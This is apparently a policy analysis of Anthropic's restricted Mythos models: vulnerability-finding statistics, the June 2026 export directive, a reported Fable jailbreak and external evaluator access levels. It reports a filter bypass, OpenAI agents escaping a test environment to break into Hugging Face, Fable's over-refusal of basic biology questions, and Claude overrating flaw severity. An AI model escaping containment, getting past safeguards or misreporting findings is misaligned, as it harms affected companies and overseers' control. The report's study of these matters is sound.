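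Mythos Preview's advantage was much clearer in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. To exploit the FreeBSD flaw, it needed to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through a gap that allowed about 304, so it split them across 15 requests. None of AISLE's models proposed this, though several proposed other approaches, which AISLE did not test.

In June, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits but was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had given partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them.

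The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one more, of low severity. Mythos Preview also produced fewer false alarms than earlier tools, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That saves the people who check the reports a good deal of work.

Restricting Mythos probably delayed attackers more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Programmers without access to Mythos could still search their own code with public models, although they would have more false alarms to sort through.

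### The cryptography weaknesses announced in December

The clearest case of two developers making similar discoveries comes from cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies' researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. These weaknesses were there all along, so anyone with sufficient skill could have found them.

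The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as their methods, so outsiders can't calculate how long one was ahead of the other. Even so, the statement shows that restricting a model to one company does not stop others from discovering the kinds of things it can find. It is weaker evidence that organisations beyond these companies could do the same, since few have comparable models. But the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

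A company can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but it may have to replace its cryptography altogether if the weakness is in the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI recommended moving to the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. These standards use different mathematics, chosen to resist quantum computers, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. The two companies had planned to finish their own move several years from now and brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Even wealthy companies that know exactly what is wrong may therefore need months to make the change.

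Withholding the methods forces attackers to rediscover the weaknesses, but they learn from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. Defenders don't know which algorithms are affected, so they can't tell which systems to replace first. Independent cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is.

The government's announcements on 2 December did not settle that question. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but not imminent, or if it affects some systems much more than others.

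Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published a weakness its AI had found in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. The discovery halved HAWK's effective key strength, CyberScoop reported, so an attack that should have taken $2^{128}$ steps would take about $2^{64}$. But NIST was still reviewing HAWK, so few systems could have depended on it and attackers had little to exploit. Publishing the weakness let NIST take it into account before people adopted the method.

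### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws.

Outsiders can follow only some of that work. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to its maintainers and publishes running totals. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that these totals exclude any flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly repairs. Those repairs may be the programme's most useful result, but nobody outside the companies can count them.

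According to Anthropic, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when the company announced the model in April. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the totals had risen to 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 flaws patched (Anthropic, 2026).

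The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled over those months, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic reported about 6.6 new flaws for each one that maintainers patched, and the number without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a harsher account of the same programme. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings in total but had listed only 7,349 of them in its public register. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, broke down the register:

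| Status on 2 November | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic counts 629 because they use different methods. Anthropic's figure includes every flaw for which "a patch has landed after the report was sent" (*About this dashboard*), whether or not the maintainers replied. Some of those patches may be unrelated to Anthropic's report. The register's "fixed" label, however, is missing from hundreds of flaws that have a patch.

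Timing also makes the results look worse. More than 4,600 of the 7,349 entries were added to the register after 8 September, and maintainers normally have 90 days under Anthropic's disclosure policy, so many probably hadn't had time to respond. But there was little progress on the older entries either, as the total marked as fixed rose by only 15, from 202 to 217, in the eight weeks after that date.

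Part of the delay was at Anthropic. In October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws from its scans of open-source software, Poireault reported. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. It also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. VulnCheck objected that this shifted the checking onto the people the programme had promised to help. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to longform.social.

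Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, published his verdicts on 34 of Anthropic's later reports. He rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but Cornelißen noted that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security companies had reviewed, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. In an analysis cited by VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some of the 10,000 flaws announced as serious in May might therefore be less severe.

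VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertised its own products in the same post, which may explain some of its harsh tone. Its main point still holds for open-source software, where Anthropic has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic may have contributed to this by originally setting aside far more funding for running the model than for open-source security organisations, although partners could also use the model to write patches.

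Others have tried to add repair capacity. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) described one such effort in October by Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM. Its 400 repairs are not far short of Anthropic's 629, but still few compared with the thousands of reports waiting for a patch.

It is harder to tell whether all this has made attacks less common. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 of the 93,450 publicly catalogued flaws of 2026 (about 0.5%) to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of the 442. VulnCheck took the low rate of exploitation as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. People may instead have fixed them before attackers could use them, which was the programme's aim. The numbers are too small to tell which explanation is right, and they leave out attacks nobody has noticed and the thousands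 of findings that Anthropic has not yet made public.

### From a published fix to an installed one

A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's totals do not include how many people have done so. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams often have to test a patch before installing it, and may have to shut a system down to do so. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October, citing research by Moody's.

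Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They no longer need a model that can find unknown flaws, only one that can turn a known flaw into an exploit.

In June Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could turn patches into exploits. Given 18 recent security patches for Firefox, the model built eight working exploits. It also built eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Axios reported that the first proof of concept for a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and that the slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours. Anthropic's public models could also turn patches into exploits with their safeguards off, but they built fewer.

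By October an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published those fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Epoch AI's test differed from Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview. But it does show that attackers could turn some published fixes into exploits without a restricted model. A power company that takes three months to install a patch is exposed to those attackers no matter how carefully Anthropic chooses its partners.

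## What happened when foreigners were cut off from two models in June 2026

A head start helps defenders only while they can use the model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days and offer a rare chance to see what customers do when they suddenly lose a frontier model.

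### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June, and customers took up Fable quickly. Companies use Vercel's gateway to send requests to many developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that within four days Fable was getting 22 requests through the gateway for every 100 sent to Anthropic's established model, Opus 4.8.

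At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

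To obey the order while serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff as well as that of every account holder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. A foreign employee could therefore use Fable through an employer's software without logging in to Claude.

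The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models. About 200 organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Many Glasswing partners therefore lost the newest model but kept the one they had used since the spring.

### The reported jailbreak

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

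The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A security researcher at the company told its chief executive, Andy Jassy, who alerted US officials, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

Anthropic described something much less serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that Fable had identified several flaws for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5,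 could write the exploit demonstration.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other public models. Officials could still worry that someone who had got past the filters once might do so again with a more dangerous request. Anthropic replied that its filters were deliberately broad, so they also blocked requests that were probably harmless, and that Amazon's technique had got past them only for requests of that kind. Testers from Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

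Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, described the underlying disagreement as whether a government can restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or whenever it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic was relying on the first standard. The second is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The government never said which standard it was using.

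Officials may have had other motives. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the government was concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentioned a separate, single-source claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

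Others suspected that the administration had imposed the ban because of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its reasons for the ban. More than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

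### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department usually changes its export rules in public, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

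These letters take effect immediately and skip much of the usual review. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such a letter. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

Lutnick cited a rule meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But he barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, and did not say how those services might use the models, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

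Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a foreigner uses its models. A user in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on deemed exports, as it once had for encryption. A deemed export occurs only when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. Anthropic probably does that when one of its foreign engineers works directly with the weights, but a foreign student in Boston who asks Fable to fix a program never sees the model's weights or source code.

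The Harvard Law Review found several reasons to doubt that the student's use counts. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release of technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. It also exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. The government could reply that foreigners can distil a hosted model and so obtain some of its technology, but the bureau exempts object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code.

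Rozenshtein offered the government a better argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build hacking tools that the export rules already cover. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, which the two sides disagreed about. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The House would have had little reason to do so if existing law clearly covered them.

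Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a hosted model is not a release. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on the case. In Bernstein's encryption case, too, the government changed the rules before an appeals court could decide whether they were lawful.

### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, Semafor reported. In practice, access now depended on a person's employer, so a French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 while an American at an unlisted company still could not. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had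 evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach someone other than the approved users.

Four days later Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

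Anthropic published a more detailed list of promises. It would let the government test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It would also quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure.

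Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also wrongly flagged more requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable had become worse at programming and refused basic biology questions. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the settlement made the public model less useful in order to block work that weaker models would still do.

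### Where customers went

If the shutdown displaced customers, usage of other suppliers' models should have risen at Anthropic's expense. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, another gateway to many developers' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, calculated how much of the text that users sent through OpenRouter went to each developer:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (Fable's launch) | 23–29 June | Change since launch week, in points |
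|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

The article's figures don't establish its conclusion that Anthropic lost users mainly to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released just after the shutdown. Between the week of Fable's launch and the last week of June, MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although its models had remained available. Much of GLM's growth could have come from people who were already using other cheap Chinese models.

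The zeros for Z.ai are also misleading. The same article's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or about 1.8% of OpenRouter's traffic in the first week. Z.ai therefore gained about five percentage points over the month rather than 6.7.

Anthropic's losses look smaller still in absolute terms. Its weekly traffic grew by about a fifth, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable came out to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, while OpenRouter's total grew by about a third.

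Vercel's data also shows only a small change. Anthropic received 61% of customers' spending on the gateway in June, down from 65% in May but in line with April. OpenAI's share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, so some customers may have moved there, although its share of tokens fell. The figures are monthly, so they include the days before the shutdown. Customers could not simply replace Fable with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had limited it to approved partners at the government's request.

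GLM-5.2's daily traffic on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold from almost nothing between 16 June and the end of the month. But customers had been turning to open-weight models since the spring, and the share of Vercel's tokens going to developers of such models rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. On OpenRouter, Chinese developers of open-weight models handled more than half of the tracked traffic by mid-April, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Token counts exaggerate the business that American companies lost, since open-weight developers received less than 4% of June spending on Vercel's gateway.

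The timing of GLM-5.2's release makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the shutdown. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) described the release as a response to the directive. Z.ai may well have chosen the date and the marketing for that reason, but it must have trained the model before the directive. Developers would probably have tried a capable new model at a fraction of Fable's price even if Fable had stayed online.

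Anthropic's revenue growth slowed briefly in June, largely because of the government's decision, the Financial Times reported (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). But by July annualized revenue was $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. In August Fable accounted for only about 11% of what American businesses spent on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors attributed this mainly to Fable's high price and to older models being good enough for most work, and considered political uncertainty a secondary factor.

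The figures suggest that most customers stayed with Anthropic and some tried GLM-5.2 for part of their work. Those who tried it did not get the level of hacking ability the government was trying to contain, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking.

The shutdown also gave Mistral, a French developer, a new sales argument, because no foreign government can switch off open-weight models that customers run on their own machines. The Next Web described this as a reason for companies to buy from Mistral. It is unknown whether they did, because neither the OpenRouter nor the Vercel analysis gives a separate figure for Mistral.

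### How allied governments responded

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A European Commission spokesman responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported. Politicians from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to the Dutch far-right politician Geert Wilders called for Europe to build more of its own AI. In a press release, the European AI Forum, an industry group, asked governments to triple public investment in European models.

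Those were demands. Most of the larger plans announced that month were already under way. Szczepanski's *Fable 5* (2026) noted that the Commission had presented its package on technological sovereignty days before the directive. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said it would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentioned this as part of a broader push for independence that the shutdown was likely to strengthen, not as a result of the shutdown.

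At least one ally moved closer to Anthropic. On 18 June, with both models still offline, the company opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement on AI safety and cybersecurity with South Korea's science ministry. It also announced deals with several Korean companies, including Naver and Samsung SDS, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. The two sides had presumably been negotiating for some time, but they went ahead despite the shutdown.

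June's announcements are evidence of what European politicians wanted, but none of this evidence measures how much public money governments moved into domestic AI because of the directive. Budgets take months to pass, and to measure the effect, officials would have to separate new spending from programmes they had already planned.

### Why 18 days is too short

Customers had little reason to make expensive changes during the shutdown. Fable had been available for only three days, so few companies could have built much around it, and Opus 4.8 still worked. Both sides also signalled that they wanted a quick settlement, and a company that expects a model back within weeks is unlikely to rewrite its software or sign a long contract with another provider.

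Rival developers had even less time to respond. Training a frontier model takes months, and building a business around it takes longer. The German company Brokat needed about four years to win half of the European market for internet banking software after the encryption controls gave it an opening.

Everyone lost the models, including Americans, so analysts can't compare foreigners who lost access with similar customers who kept it. Gateway data are also skewed, because gateway customers can switch models more easily than most.

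The directive's effects could outlast the shutdown. A foreign bank might conclude that Washington could switch off its AI supplier, and favour an open-weight model when its contract comes up for renewal in 2027. Or it might decide that the episode was a one-off. The law professor Théodore Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether or not the security concern behind it was sound. Usage figures from June can't show which conclusion buyers have drawn.

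### Arguments over controlling hosted models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the June order led other countries to see American models as a risk. They note that Chinese developers narrowed the gap despite three years of chip restrictions. They think the restrictions may even have helped by forcing China to develop cheaper models and give them away. That is possible, but nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted.

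Their argument about staff is stronger. Up to 70% of technical employees at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. The order did not cover those who are now citizens or permanent residents, but a ban on foreign nationals still shuts out many of the people who build these models. Rozenshtein noted that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Chatham House added that cutting off allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

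William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls during the encryption dispute of the 1990s, saw problems with both strict controls and free exports. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that strict controls encourage buyers to find alternatives and other countries to develop them, as happened with encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment. But he also thought that exporting freely would let China and Russia obtain American technology, and that such leaks matter more now that the United States has a close competitor. The best policy he offered was to innovate faster.

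Another approach is to control hosted access together with chips and weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule limited chip exports by country and required licences for some weights, until the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The Remote Access Security Act could add controls on use over a network. Combining these controls is attractive because each covers a gap in the others. Limits on chips make it harder for a foreign company to train its own frontier model, but don't stop it from using or distilling an American one. Limits on hosted access make using or distilling an American model harder, but don't stop the company from training its own. Hoefer did not take a side, but acknowledged that there is a good reason to act early, because a government can't take back a capability once it has spread.

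The June order was not a fair test of the layered approach, because it was an emergency measure against one company and foreigners could still use most other American models. But it did expose a serious practical problem with the approach. A developer must know who its users are before it can apply different rules to them.

ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* drew a different lesson, that the government could effectively switch off one of the world's most advanced AI systems with a single directive. Anthropic withdrew Fable everywhere within hours, and its customers had no copies to keep using. The government never had that power over encryption programs such as PGP. People kept copying PGP while prosecutors investigated its author.

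*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggested that hosted models may be harder to regulate than software, because companies have to monitor users and judge their intentions. The disagreement is partly about what the government wants to achieve, since turning off a hosted model for everyone is easy, but turning it off only for foreigners or criminals is much harder. The encryption rules, despite their faults, let Americans keep strong encryption, whereas the June order cut them off from Fable too.

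The government's power over Fable also depended on Anthropic being an American company that still held the only copies of the weights. By 17 June, five days after Lutnick sent his letter, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and neither he nor Z.ai could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

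## Who can test a model that the public cannot use

After Z.ai published GLM-5.2, outsiders could test it without the company's permission, and the British and American government testing centres did. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and therefore who could check the company's claims about it.

### What public testing provides

A public model gets far more testers than a developer could hire. The extra testers matter most for finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in a million. An evaluator who sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer, while public users who together send 10 million are almost certain to get one, though someone still has to notice and report it.

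Outsiders can also repeat one another's tests of public models. The reader who exposed false alarms in AISLE's experiment with small models didn't have to ask for access. Journalists and academics can likewise test a public model without asking, choose their own questions, and publish what they find.

People find some failures while using a model for ordinary work. The users who complained in July that Fable refused basic biology questions presumably wanted the answers rather than to test the model.

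A public hosted model allows less scrutiny than an open-weight one. The developer can change or retire it, which makes old results hard to reproduce. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that safeguards on a released model can hide the upper limit of its abilities, and that usage limits can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics.

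Mythos Preview lost nearly all the benefits of public testing. Fable brought many of them back, except for the abilities behind its filters.

| Benefit of public release | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Fable and Mythos 5.2 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent testers | Only approved partners and chosen evaluators | Anyone with an account can test Fable, but only approved users can test Mythos |
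| Reproducible results | Only for others with access | For general abilities, but not for most restricted uses |
| Research without permission | None on the model itself | On Fable |
| Failures found in ordinary use | Only by partners | By the public on Fable, and by approved users on Mythos |

In the results Anthropic published for version 5.2, Fable scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and anyone with access to Fable can try to reproduce that score. Mythos scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, and 85.1% on a protein design test, but someone who tried to reproduce those scores with Fable would run into its filters. The public is therefore least able to check the results that Anthropic gives as its reason for restricting Mythos.

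### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic published a system card (its safety report) for Mythos Preview and a technical post about the model's hacking abilities. The company claimed the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one case, the company said, the model had combined four flaws into an attack that broke through both a browser's protections and the operating system's. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life.

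Outsiders could check a few of these claims. Carlini had described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a server by sending it a small amount of data. Willison found a matching fix, dated 25 March, on OpenBSD's public list of patches. He then checked the code's history and saw that most of the surrounding lines were 25 to 27 years old. This was good evidence that the flaw was real and had gone unnoticed for decades, but he couldn't tell from it how much human help the model had needed or how many failed attempts came first. Carlini also mentioned flaws in Linux, but Willison could only guess which ones he meant.

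Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of its evidence. Almost all of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. But sceptics had to rely on the company's own count of the flaws.

Sceptics without access also couldn't compare Mythos Preview fairly with other models. They could give cheap models the FreeBSD code that Anthropic had used as an example, as AISLE did, but they couldn't give Mythos Preview the same simplified task. That made it hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success came from the model and how much came from the surrounding software or the money spent running it.

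The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and used its own tests. The model's strong results supported Anthropic's claim that it was unusually good at hacking. Because AISI had tested it on exercises, the results did not show whether it had found thousands of serious flaws in real software.

Evidence about the real flaws came later, as maintainers assessed Anthropic's reports. Daniel Stenberg rejected more than half of the later curl reports he assessed in public, which suggests outsiders were right not to accept the company's totals unchecked. If the final version of Mythos Preview had been public, anyone could also have used it to rerun the early comparisons that were made with an older version.

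### Levels of access for evaluators

When the public can't test a model, external evaluators do much of the testing. These are groups outside the developer that test its models or inspect its safety work. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators need access to the model, information about it and time.

An evaluator with black-box access can send requests and read the answers, but can't see inside the model. Even so, the evaluator may get more access than a customer. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI let METR use both a "railfree" version and the final one, and showed it the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

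Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability of each possible next word. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking a dangerous option from a list. An evaluator who can see the probabilities would detect this with one request, while an evaluator with black-box access would need about a thousand requests to expect to see that choice once. Grey-box access can also let evaluators train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden.

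Evaluators with white-box access can examine and change the model's internal state as it runs, and see how small changes to the weights would affect its output. This helps them find dangerous behaviour that they might never trigger by asking questions. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, because evaluators can work at its offices or through a special connection to its servers.

The information a developer gives outside evaluators ranges from brief summaries to full records of the training data, the model's safeguards and the developer's own tests. At the low end, a developer might only confirm that its results don't contradict the evaluator's. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance. At the high end, a developer would share complete test reports and transcripts.

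Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week to test them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

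| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, so the model fits the description for AL3. An evaluator with black-box access could get the results that AISI published, such as the share of exercises solved.

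Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. An evaluator could reveal how to get around a model's filters, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and escorts for visitors.

Evaluators can get very little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, which METR published in August. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their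 report.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more access makes an audit more accurate. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power.

In one task, the probe estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. If $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a person $x$ and $a$ marks the person's group, the gap between the groups is

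$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|.$$

Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the quantity being estimated is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them.

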